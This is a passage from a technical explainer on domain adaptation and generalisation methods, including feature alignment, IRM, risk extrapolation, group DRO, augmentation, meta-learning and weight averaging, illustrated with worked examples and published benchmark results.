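Feature alignment adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the domains' feature distributions. CORAL, which Sun and Saenko introduced in 2016, compares the covariance matrices of two domains. These show how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' corresponding entries, divided by 4d² for d features.

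MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, uses a kernel k(u, v), which measures how similar two feature values are, for example e^(−(u−v)²/2). If A and A′ are the features of two random patients from one hospital, and B and B′ those of two from another, then

MMD² = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)]

With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. CORAL can miss differences that MMD detects. Suppose the only feature is 1 for old patients and 0 for young ones. Its variance is 0.16 both in a hospital with 20% old patients and in one with 80%, so the CORAL penalty is zero, whereas MMD² is about 0.28.

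DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network of Ganin and co-workers (2016), measures the difference with a classifier. In each training step,

1. the network computes the features, from which one classifier predicts the label and another predicts the domain,
2. both classifiers adjust their parameters to reduce their own errors, and
3. the feature network adjusts its parameters to reduce the label error but increase the domain error.

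DANN trains the feature network to confuse the domain classifier by reversing the sign of the classifier's gradient before passing it back to the feature network. If a good domain classifier does no better than chance, the features are aligned across domains.

Developers can use the same penalty D for adaptation and generalisation. With a source P and unlabelled inputs from the target Q, adaptation minimises

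source risk + strength × D(Φ(P), Φ(Q))

With sources P₁ to P_k, generalisation minimises

average source risk + strength × the sum of D(Φ(P_i), Φ(P_j)) over all pairs of sources

The second formula does not include the target. In terms of the Ben-David bound, the adaptation penalty reduces the divergence between source and target, while the generalisation penalty reduces only the divergences among the sources. A network can therefore give photographs, paintings and cartoons the same feature distribution and still give sketches a different one.

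### When label frequencies differ

In 2019, Zhao and co-workers raised the more basic objection that alignment can force errors when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose a scan shows perfectly who is ill, and 20% of patients are ill in one hospital and 55% in another. A network trained without alignment could classify every patient correctly. But if alignment gives the features the same distribution in both hospitals, the predictions also have the same distribution, so the network labels the same share r of patients as ill in each. Its error rate is then at least |r − 0.2| in the first hospital and at least |r − 0.55| in the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.35 for any r.

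Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) give the general form of this result in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. The distance between two domains' label distributions is at most the distance between their feature distributions plus the model's risks on both domains. Perfect alignment reduces the feature distance to zero, so the two risks must add up to at least the distance between the label distributions.

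In domain adaptation, the network can make all its errors on the target, where developers have no labels and will not notice them. In domain generalisation, both hospitals are labelled sources, so the conflict shows up as a higher training loss.

Class-conditional alignment avoids this conflict by matching ill patients with ill patients and healthy patients with healthy ones. It suits generalisation better than adaptation because every source example has a label. But the mix within a class can also differ between domains. If a class contains the digits 0 to 4 and one domain has many more zeros than another, the class has a different distribution of shapes in each, and Arjovsky and colleagues expect the method to fail.

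### Invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to show how invariance could help. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the final label in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. A digit's shape predicts its label correctly 75% of the time in all three domains.

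Pooled training favours colour because colour is right 85% of the time on average in the training domains, against 75% for shape. When the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right in both training domains. But a rule that follows colour is right only 10% of the time in the test domain.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which one final classifier w is the best choice in every source domain at once:

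minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimising R_e(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, for every source e

If labels, shape and colour are all coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is squared loss, the best prediction from colour is 0.6 × colour in the first training domain and 0.8 × colour in the second. No single classifier based on colour is best in both, so the constraint rules out colour. The best prediction from shape is 0.5 × shape in both domains, so the constraint allows shape. But with the 0–1 loss, predicting the same value as the colour would be the best use of colour in both domains, and the constraint would not exclude it.

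Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every source at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore fixes the classifier at w = 1 and penalises the gradient of the risk:

Σ_e R_e(Φ) + λ Σ_e [dR_e(w × Φ)/dw at w = 1]²

The gradient is zero when scaling the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the risk. The compromise prediction 0.7 × colour has a gradient of 0.14 in one training domain and −0.14 in the other, which gives a penalty of 0.039λ. Its squared errors in the two domains add up to 1.02, compared with 1.50 for 0.5 × shape, which has no penalty. The shape rule therefore has the lower total of error and penalty once λ exceeds about 12.

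### Extrapolating the risks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) starts from the fact that a fixed model's risk changes linearly as the proportions in a domain change. The rule "follow the colour" has an error of 0.1 where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and 0.2 where it agrees 80% of the time. Extrapolating to 70% agreement gives an error of 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is worse than the shape rule's 0.25. The method MM-REx minimises the worst risk over such extrapolated domains, up to a limit that developers set. Without extrapolation, minimising the worse of the two training risks would still favour colour, since 0.2 is less than 0.25.

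V-REx, the simpler version, adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

Σ_e R_e(f) + β Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f))

With the 0–1 loss, this comes to 0.30 + 0.0025β for the colour rule and 0.50 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower value when β is above 80.

A relation can be invariant across domains without giving equal risks. If one hospital's diagnoses contain more mistakes than another's, even the correct rule has a higher error there, and V-REx may equalise the risks by making predictions worse for the other hospital. In simulations with this kind of unequal noise, V-REx did poorly and IRM did better.

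IRM struggled when *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* added covariate shift to Colored MNIST, for example by making some digits more common in one training domain. At strong levels of shift, none of 340 random settings of IRM beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 2% to 24% of them, depending on the kind of shift, so it also needed careful tuning.

### The reported accuracies

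| Training | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect use of shape alone (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |

IRM and both versions of REx come close to the best accuracy possible without colour. However, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that some of these results depended on tuning with the test set. When the paper used each of the three domains as the target in turn and chose settings by source validation, pooled training, IRM and V-REx all averaged about 52%. A model that gets 75% on two of the targets and follows colour on the reversed one would average 53%, so all three methods probably failed on the reversed domain.

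Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, attribute much of this failure to source validation, which favours models that use colour. They first train a network to predict the domain from an image and its label, so that it picks out features whose link with the label varies between domains, such as colour. They then pair each image with one that has similar values of these features but a different label, in both the training and validation data, so that colour no longer predicts the label. Without using test data for training or model selection, they raised average accuracy over the three target domains to 71.2% and reached 69.7% on the reversed domain. The source domains therefore contained enough information to reject colour, but ordinary source validation did not use it.

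### Too few domains to expose a false invariance

Colored MNIST has one unreliable feature and two training domains that reveal it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studied what happens when there are more such features. In its model, some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the means of the others vary. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, linear IRM finds the right predictor when there are more source domains than varying features. Otherwise, its solution relies on features that vary.

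Suppose, for example, that two features have means of 2 and 1 for ill patients in one hospital, and means of 1 and 2 in another. For healthy patients the means have the opposite sign, and the spread is the same everywhere. Each feature's relation to illness differs between the hospitals, but the sum of the features has a mean of 3 for ill patients and −3 for healthy ones in both, so it looks invariant. In a third hospital, where the means for ill patients are −2 and −1, a classifier based on the sum would tend to label ill patients as healthy. Training data from another hospital with means of 1 and 1 for ill patients would have exposed the problem, because the mean of the sum there would be 2 instead of 3.

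Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that, with too few domains, a predictor that uses only varying features can have a lower training risk than the best invariant one. IRM's objective then favours that predictor. For 100 inputs and a linear representation of rank 50, the guarantee in the original IRM paper requires about 52 sufficiently different source domains, whereas PACS offers three. Arjovsky and colleagues call this guarantee pessimistic and note that two domains were enough in their experiments.

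The result is worse for non-linear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the ideal invariant one on inputs typical of the source domains, and like one trained on the pooled source data almost everywhere else. It nearly minimises the IRM objective, but its accuracy is close to zero when a new domain reverses the unreliable relations. This is possible because the source data do not constrain predictions on inputs far from their own, so a flexible network can switch rules there with almost no increase in the objective. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but does not show that training would find it. Even with unlimited data from each source, a low IRM loss therefore does not guarantee good performance on a target that differs strongly from the sources. The same objection applies to V-REx and similar objectives.

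### A zero penalty without invariance

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues recognised that predictors that are not invariant might pass this test, but left open how serious the problem was. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) examines this problem.

The problem occurs in a version of Colored MNIST with cleaner labels, where the shape agrees with the label 90% of the time instead of 75% and everything else stays the same. One possible model predicts 0.96 × shape when shape and colour agree, and 0.29 × shape when they disagree (0.9557 and 0.2943 before rounding). With squared loss, the unrounded model's gradient penalty is exactly zero in both training domains. Yet its predictions depend on colour, and their meaning changes with the domain. Of the images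 for which it predicts 0.96, 97% have the label +1 in the first training domain, but only half do in the test domain.

| Prediction | Penalty | Average squared error in training | Squared error in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × shape | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.96 or 0.29 × shape, depending on colour | 0 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

IRMv1 selects the second model however large λ is, because both penalties are zero and the second model has lower training error. The two models agree on the label of every image, so this choice harms the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy. With the benchmark's own figure of 75%, the problem does not arise for models that treat the two labels symmetrically, because only the shape rule and the constant prediction 0 have zero penalty.

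### Predicting from causes alone

In the causal version of the argument, the outcome being predicted should depend on its causes in the same way in every domain. If exposure to a chemical causes an illness, a given exposure should have the same effect in every hospital, whereas the results of a test that reacts to the illness may change with the equipment. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and co-workers introduced in 2016, searches for the causes by fitting a regression to each subset of the inputs and testing whether the errors have the same distribution in every domain. With 20 inputs, this requires more than a million regressions.

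An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what this approach gains and what it costs. Let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ an effect:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², and X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The two source domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Pooled regression on both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16, with an average squared error of 0.94. The causal rule, which uses X₁ as its prediction, has an average squared error of 15.

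If an intervention sets X₂ to a million for everyone, the pooled model's error becomes enormous, but the causal rule's error does not change. Arjovsky and colleagues state that only a predictor based on the direct causes has the lowest worst-case risk over all such interventions. But most changes are milder. Suppose the target has σ² = 15 and the noise in X₂ has variance v instead of 1. The pooled model's error is then about 0.06 + 0.88v, so the causal rule is better only if v exceeds 17. A developer who drops the effect, X₂, gives up a great deal of accuracy to protect against a change that may never happen.

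Nastl and Hardt tested the causal approach on real data in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). According to Reddy and colleagues, Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs of 16 tabular prediction tasks into four groups: causes (chosen conservatively), arguable causes, effects of the label, and other inputs. Models that used all the inputs did better than those restricted to causes or arguable causes, both in the training domains and in new ones.

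The theorem concerns the worst case over arbitrary interventions, while the 16 tasks contain changes that actually occurred, so this result does not contradict the theorem. The result is still evidence against using causal selection as a general method for tables of this kind.

Reddy and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the hidden confounders discussed under concept drift. If an important cause is missing from the table, an input that is not a cause can stand in for it. For example, a chronic cough suggests that a patient smokes, so it can help predict heart disease without causing it. In their simulation, adding an input that carried information about the hidden factor improved predictions in new domains. Their measurements on real tables are weaker evidence, but the mechanism requires only a recorded input that carries information about an unrecorded cause, which must be common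 in medical and census records.

For images, the cause is not always clear. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the view that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label. If so, P(Y|X) should be stable across domains, and training on pooled data has a good chance of working. When the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the disease causes both, so P(Y|X) is more likely to vary. Invariance methods can therefore help more with tasks like this than with the object-recognition tasks on which researchers usually test them.

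### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong and colleagues ask what a model must satisfy to be the best possible in every domain. Two conditions are necessary. The model must be optimal on each source, and its features must retain all the information in the input about the causal factors. Optimality on the sources becomes sufficient, given that the sources cover all causal factors, if one of the following also holds:

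- the features depend only on the causal factors,
- the sources cover every combination of causal and other factors, or
- the model stays optimal under every transformation of the input that leaves the causal factors unchanged.

With a few source domains, developers cannot verify these extra requirements, so methods only push a model towards them. Vuong and colleagues argue that this pressure can break a necessary condition. Alignment does so when label frequencies differ, because it raises the source risk. Compressing the features too strongly can also remove information that the target requires. When they increased the strength of this compression a hundredfold in a test on PACS, accuracy on photographs barely changed (97.7% to 97.5%), but accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. The model apparently relied on clues that were enough for the source styles but that sketches do not share.

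The conditions do not cover Colored MNIST. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, so the shape rule is not optimal in either and fails the first necessary condition, even though it is the rule we want. Vuong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the causal factors contain all the information an image has about its label. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not cover it either, because no model can both ignore colour and minimise the source loss. Both analyses therefore apply where a single rule is best in every domain, which is also where pooled training is most likely to work.

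To avoid the conflict over label frequencies, Vuong and colleagues align features only among inputs for which the model predicts similar label probabilities. They say this method beat all baselines on all five datasets, but their own results show that it did not when no method averaged its parameters during training. Without averaging, for example, DANN scored 78.6% on VLCS and the new method scored 76.4%.

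### When label frequencies and appearance both change

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, separate the two kinds of change in a bound. Let π_P(c) and π_Q(c) be the frequencies of class c in the sources and the target, and R_{P,c} the model's source risk on that class. Then

R_Q ≤ R_P + Σ_c |π_Q(c) − π_P(c)| R_{P,c} + L Σ_c π_Q(c) W(P_c, Q_c)

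W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the source features of class c would have to move for their distribution to match the target's. L limits how fast the loss can change as the features move.

The specialist clinic from the first section illustrates the middle term. Half of its patients are ill, compared with 20% in the hospital, but the age mix within each class is the same, so W is zero. The rule "old means ill" misclassifies 40% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The bound is 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31, and the true error is 0.25. If the rule made few mistakes in either class, a change in label frequencies would increase the error only slightly.

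RC-ALIGN, the method proposed by Yeom and colleagues, combines the usual classification loss with a penalty that pulls each example's features towards the average for the same class in other source domains, and away from the averages for other classes. Because it aligns class by class, it does not require equal label frequencies. Training also simulates the move to a new domain by holding out one source at a time, adapting the model on the others and using the held-out source to guide the update. Yeom and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on data with many rare classes.

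The theoretical case for the alignment penalty is weaker than the bound suggests. To connect the penalty to the bound, Yeom and colleagues prove that the average Wasserstein distance is at most the sum of the penalty, a measure of spread, and the diameter of the feature space (the largest distance between any two points in it). But no Wasserstein distance can exceed the diameter, so the inequality would hold even if the penalty were left out of training. It therefore cannot show that reducing the penalty brings an unseen domain closer.

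## Training for a range of possible targets

Invariance methods look for one relation that holds in every domain. Developers can instead prepare a model for many possible targets, for example by minimising the worst risk over a set of them, creating artificial domains or averaging several models.

### Minimising the worst-case risk

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a set U of possible targets:

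minimise over f: the maximum of R_Q(f) over all Q in U

U could contain every distribution close to the source. Suppose that in the invented hospital, this means every distribution in which each combination of age and illness is at most five times as common as in the source. "Old means ill" is wrong about 16% of the hospital's patients, so the worst distribution in U makes these patients 80% of the total. In that distribution, 40% of patients are young and ill and 40% are old and healthy, which is implausible for a hospital. This U also does not help developers choose a rule. Any rule's worst-case error is five times its ordinary error, up to a limit of 100%, so the rule with the lowest ordinary error is still the best choice.

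Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, avoid such implausible targets by dividing the training data into known groups. In group DRO, U contains only mixtures of these groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the objective becomes

minimise over f: the maximum of R_g(f) over all groups g

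Suppose two hospitals supply 90% and 10% of the training data, and developers can choose between two rules:

| Rule | Error in the first hospital (90%) | Error in the second hospital (10%) | Pooled error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 40% |
| B | 12% | 20% | 12.8% | 20% |

Pooled training selects A and group DRO selects B. If a share s of the target's patients resemble those of the second hospital and the rest resemble those of the first, A's error is (5 + 35s)% and B's is (12 + 8s)%. B's error stays between 12% and 20% for every mixture. A is more accurate when s is below about 26%, so developers who choose B lose accuracy when the target resembles the pooled data.

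The guarantee covers only these mixtures. Suppose 20% of patients are old in one source hospital and 40% in another, and developers can use only constant rules. "Nobody is ill" has errors of 0.20 and 0.30, and "everybody is ill" has errors of 0.80 and 0.70, so group DRO selects "nobody is ill", with a guaranteed error of at most 0.30. The rule's error is 0.55 in the geriatric ward, which is not a mixture of the two hospitals because 90% of its patients are old. A third hospital that diagnoses the illness by different criteria would not be a mixture either, and the rule could have any error there.

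### How group DRO updates its weights

A neural network learns gradually, so group DRO adjusts the weights of the groups while it trains the model. Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. In each step, the algorithm

1. computes the model's loss on examples from a group,
2. multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size,
3. rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and
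4. changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose the two hospitals start with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the model behaves like rule A, the loss is its error rate and η is 1. Each round of updates multiplies the ratio of the second hospital's weight to the first's by e^(0.40 − 0.05), or about 1.42. After four rounds the second hospital's weight is 0.31, and rule B then has the lower weighted error. Sagawa and colleagues found that an older algorithm, which concentrated on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, was sometimes unstable.

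In this example, developers could also have reached rule B by giving both hospitals the same fixed weight. But sometimes no fixed weights will select the rule with the lowest worst-case error. Suppose the choice is between rule A, with errors of 5% and 40%, a second rule with errors of 40% and 5%, and a third with an error of 25% in both hospitals. The third rule has the lowest worst-case error, but for any fixed weights, one of the other two has a weighted average error of 22.5% or less. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss and the set of models are both convex, but give a counterexample for the non-convex losses typical of neural networks.

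### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which an irrelevant feature is correlated with the label. Each combination of label and irrelevant feature formed a group. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the data. In MultiNLI, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" were more common in contradictions.

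| Task | Training | Pooled training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
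| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the networks classified almost every training example correctly. The training loss was therefore close to zero even in the worst group, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. Importance weights lose their effect in large networks for a similar reason. The rare groups still had high error on new images because the networks had memorised the few training examples from those groups.

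A strong L2 penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it has to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on another. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, pooled training fitted the rarest cases poorly and classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation also made performance on the training images a better guide to performance on new ones. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty did not help, but early stopping did. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

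A model's accuracy on small groups can still be lower on new data than in training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a setting that developers choose. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Every group in these tests also occurred in training, so the tests show robustness to new proportions of known groups, not to unseen domains. When researchers use the source domains as groups and test on a new domain, the results are much weaker. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) reports average accuracy across five DomainBed datasets of 60.7% for group DRO and 63.3% for pooled training. Group DRO's worst-case guarantee covers only mixtures of the source domains, so a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has no guarantee on sketches.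 Group DRO also concentrates on whichever source has the highest loss, even if the loss is higher only because more of that source's labels are wrong.

On Colored MNIST, the rule that group DRO selects depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the two training domains, it selects the colour rule, for the reason given under risk extrapolation. If each combination of label and colour is a group, the colour rule is always wrong in two of the four groups, while the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in each. Group DRO then selects the shape rule. The mixtures of these four groups include the reversed test domain. But developers can define such groups only if they already suspect that colour is misleading.

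### Creating new domains from the source data

Data augmentation can imitate other domains. Its simplest forms alter one image at a time, like the random colour changes that helped on Camelyon17.

Mixup combines two examples. With a random λ between 0 and 1, it creates

new input = λx + (1 − λ)x′, new label = λy + (1 − λ)y′

Mixup blends two images and their labels, so 70% of a photograph of a dog and 30% of a painting of a house become one image labelled "0.7 dog, 0.3 house". Inter-domain Mixup takes the two images from different source domains, which prepares the model for inputs between those domains. Cha and colleagues found that ordinary Mixup raised accuracy on the source domains of PACS from 96.6% to 97.3%, but accuracy on the held-out domain was 84.8%, compared with 85.3% without it. Inter-domain Mixup averaged 63.4% on the five datasets, practically the same as pooled training. A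 blended image resembles neither an ordinary picture nor a new style, which may be why the method helps so little.

MixStyle changes an image's style more directly. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, start from the observation that the first layers of a convolutional network capture style, such as the difference between a photograph and a sketch. Each channel of such a layer measures one simple feature at every position in the image. Its mean μ and standard deviation σ over all positions describe the style, while the pattern of high and low values describes the content. MixStyle replaces a value z in image x with

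σ_mix (z − μ(x))/σ(x) + μ_mix

where μ_mix and σ_mix are weighted averages of the statistics of x and another image x′. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for a photograph, and 4 and 6 for a painting. Halfway between the two styles, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation 4, so a value of 12 in the photograph becomes 4 × 1 + 7 = 11. It is still one standard deviation above the mean, and the image keeps its label.

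MixStyle needs no extra parameters and does not change the training loss. Zhou and colleagues report gains in classifying objects, finding matching images and reinforcement learning. In a later paper, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), they mixed the statistics of labelled and pseudo-labelled images, so the method can also be used for domain adaptation.

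The benefits do not carry over to every dataset. When Cha and colleagues ran MixStyle themselves, it raised accuracy on PACS from 84.2% to 85.2% but lowered it on OfficeHome from 67.6% to 60.4% and on DomainNet from 44.0% to 34.0%. PACS has seven classes, while OfficeHome has 65 and DomainNet has 345. Colour and texture may be more useful for telling similar objects apart in the two larger sets of classes, and mixing the statistics removes some of that information.

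Fourier amplitude mixing has a similar aim. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitudes carry much of an image's contrast and texture, and phases much of the arrangement of its edges. Developers therefore mix the amplitudes of two images, keep the phases of the first and convert the result back into an image.

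For example, the Fourier transform of a two-pixel image (a, b) consists of a + b and a − b. The amplitudes are the absolute values of these numbers, and the phases are their signs. A photograph with pixels (200, 100) has amplitudes of 300 and 100, both with a plus sign. A sketch with pixels (10, 250) has amplitudes of 260 and 240, the second with a minus sign. Averaging the amplitudes gives 280 and 170, and combining these with the photograph's signs gives the pixels (225, 55). The new image has more contrast than the photograph, but its left pixel is still the brighter one.

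In domain randomisation, developers generate training data with a simulator and randomly vary settings such as the lighting, textures and camera position. They aim for variation so wide that the real world looks like one more variation. The method can cover changes that no source domain contains, but only those the simulator can produce. If a driving simulator cannot produce raindrops on the lens, random lighting will not prepare the model for them.

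### Why synthetic domains cannot anticipate concept drift

All these methods take their labels from existing examples or, in a simulator, from a fixed rule. They can produce new inputs, but they have no information about a new relation between inputs and labels. Suppose the hospital in the earlier vaccine example has scans from before the vaccine. However developers change the scans' brightness or contrast, 60% of the scans of old patients will still have the label "ill".

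Augmentation can protect a model when concept drift changes the relation between the label and a feature that developers know is unreliable. In Colored MNIST, giving every digit a random colour would force the model to rely on shape, much as training on greyscale images did. The model would then ignore colour, so it could work in the target without learning how colour and label are related there.

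The same step can make a model worse if the feature matters. Random colours would make it harder to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9 that is still labelled 6. Developers therefore have to know which changes leave the label unchanged, and that is itself an assumption about the target.

### Holding out a source domain in each training step

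Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which *Learning to Generalize* (2017) introduced, uses the differences between the real sources. In each training step, the algorithm treats one source as a virtual target and the others as virtual sources. It tries out a small update that reduces the loss on the virtual sources, then checks how that update affects the loss on the virtual target. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes the two losses that MLDG minimises together. With a weight β for the second, the objective is

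L₁(θ) + β L₂(θ − α∇L₁(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the virtual sources and the virtual target, α is the size of the trial update and ∇L₁ is the gradient of L₁, the direction in which L₁ rises fastest. For a small α, the second loss is approximately

L₂(θ) − α ∇L₁(θ)·∇L₂(θ)

The dot product of the two gradients is positive when an update that lowers the loss on the virtual sources also lowers it on the virtual target. Suppose the gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so a trial update with α = 0.1 raises the loss on the virtual target by about 0.3. MLDG then adjusts the parameters to reduce both losses and this conflict between the gradients. Leave-one-domain-out selection also holds out sources, but only to choose settings, not to train the model.

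MLDG prepares a model for targets that differ from the sources in the way the sources differ from one another. It fails when all the sources share the same misleading feature. In Colored MNIST, an update that makes the model rely more on colour improves performance on both training domains, whichever one the algorithm holds out, so MLDG does not prepare the model for the test domain, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

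Having few source domains also gives meta-learning few different shifts to practise on. Wang and colleagues state that meta-learning performs well with a very large number of domains, but PACS offers only three sources for each target. Across the five datasets used by Cha and colleagues, MLDG averaged 63.6% accuracy, 0.3 points more than pooled training. MetaReg, which uses meta-learning to learn a penalty on the classifier's parameters, had a published accuracy of 43.6% on DomainNet, compared with 40.9% for pooled training. But when Cha and colleagues trained the pooled model for three times as many steps, it reached 44.0%.

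### Averaging the parameters of a model

Developers can also average the parameters of several versions of a network instead of changing the data or the loss. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) explains the idea behind stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages versions from a single training run. Training often moves around a region of good parameter values without reaching its centre, and the average of several versions lies closer to the centre than most of them do.

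SWA saves a version of the model only every few passes through the data, while SWAD, by Cha and colleagues, includes the parameters from every training step in its average. SWAD starts averaging when the loss on source validation data stops falling, and ends when that loss has stayed more than 20% or 30%, depending on the dataset, above its value when averaging began. This leaves out versions from before the model has learned enough and after it begins to overfit. On PACS and VLCS, SWAD's average accuracy on held-out domains was 83.0%, compared with 81.6% for SWA with a constant learning rate.

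SWAD beat pooled training on all five datasets and raised the average from 63.3% to 66.9%. Some of this gain came from training longer on DomainNet. The average gain was 2.7 points over a pooled model that Cha and colleagues trained for equally long. SWAD can also be combined with other methods, and with CORAL it reached 67.3%.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called DiWA. It fine-tunes the same pretrained network many times, with different learning rates, augmentations and data orders, and then averages the weights of the resulting models.

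Averaging works only if the runs remain compatible. Suppose the first unit in one network detects ears and the second detects wheels, while in another network they are the other way round. Both networks work well, but each unit in their average responds to a mix of ears and wheels. DiWA therefore starts every run from the same parameters and avoids extreme training settings. Developers can also add models one at a time, starting with the most accurate on validation data, and keep only those that improve the average.

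| Training, all by Ramé and colleagues | Average accuracy on five datasets |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 64.6% |
| Averaging along one run | 66.6% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8% |
| Averaging the predictions of 20 runs | 67.1% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1% |

Most of the gain comes from averaging itself, since using 20 separate runs adds only 0.2 points over averaging along one run. DiWA needs far more computation during training, but in use it takes no more than a single model, whereas averaging predictions requires running all 20.

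### Do flat minima explain the gain?

Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's success to flat minima. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. The argument is that moving to a new domain shifts the loss surface a little, so a model in the middle of a flat region will still have a low loss. They prove a bound of the form

target risk < worst source loss near the chosen parameters + ½ × average divergence between sources and target + an allowance for sample size

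Flatness affects only the first term. The divergence, which compares the domains' input distributions, reaches its maximum of 2 when the source and target have no inputs in common, as with photographs and sketches. Half of it is then 1, which no error rate can exceed, so the bound is uninformative. The proof also assumes the same labelling rule in every domain, which excludes concept drift.

Ramé and colleagues raise a further objection based on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for flat minima directly. In tests by Cha and colleagues, SAM averaged 64.5%, SWAD 66.9%, and the two together 65.5%. SAM's lower score alone does not refute the flatness explanation, because Cha and colleagues found on PACS that SWAD's minima were flatter than SAM's. But if flatness were the main cause, one would expect adding SAM to help, or at least not to lower SWAD's average by 1.4 points. Cha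 and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the model versions being averaged too similar, but this explanation already relies on something other than flatness.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested the general claim on many trained models. Simple measures of sharpness can differ between two sets of parameters that give identical predictions. For example, a model that predicts u × v × x makes the same predictions with u = v = 2 as with u = 20 and v = 0.2, but one common measure, u² + v², is 8 in the first case and about 400 in the second. To avoid this problem, they used adaptive sharpness, which scales each parameter's change to that parameter's size.

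Among 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, the flatter ones consistently had higher error on drawings and other shifted test sets. The researchers point to the learning rate, because a high one tends to lead to flatter minima but also moves the model further from CLIP's original features, which are more robust. For 50 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04, even on a shifted test set where error ranged from 45% to 95%. These are correlations between finished models, so they do not show that SWAD fails, but they make flatness a poor general explanation of accuracy on new domains.

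### Averaging as a way to reduce variance

Ramé and colleagues offer another explanation. If several networks have similar parameters, averaging the parameters gives almost the same predictions as averaging the networks' outputs. For M models and squared loss, the expected error on the target is approximately
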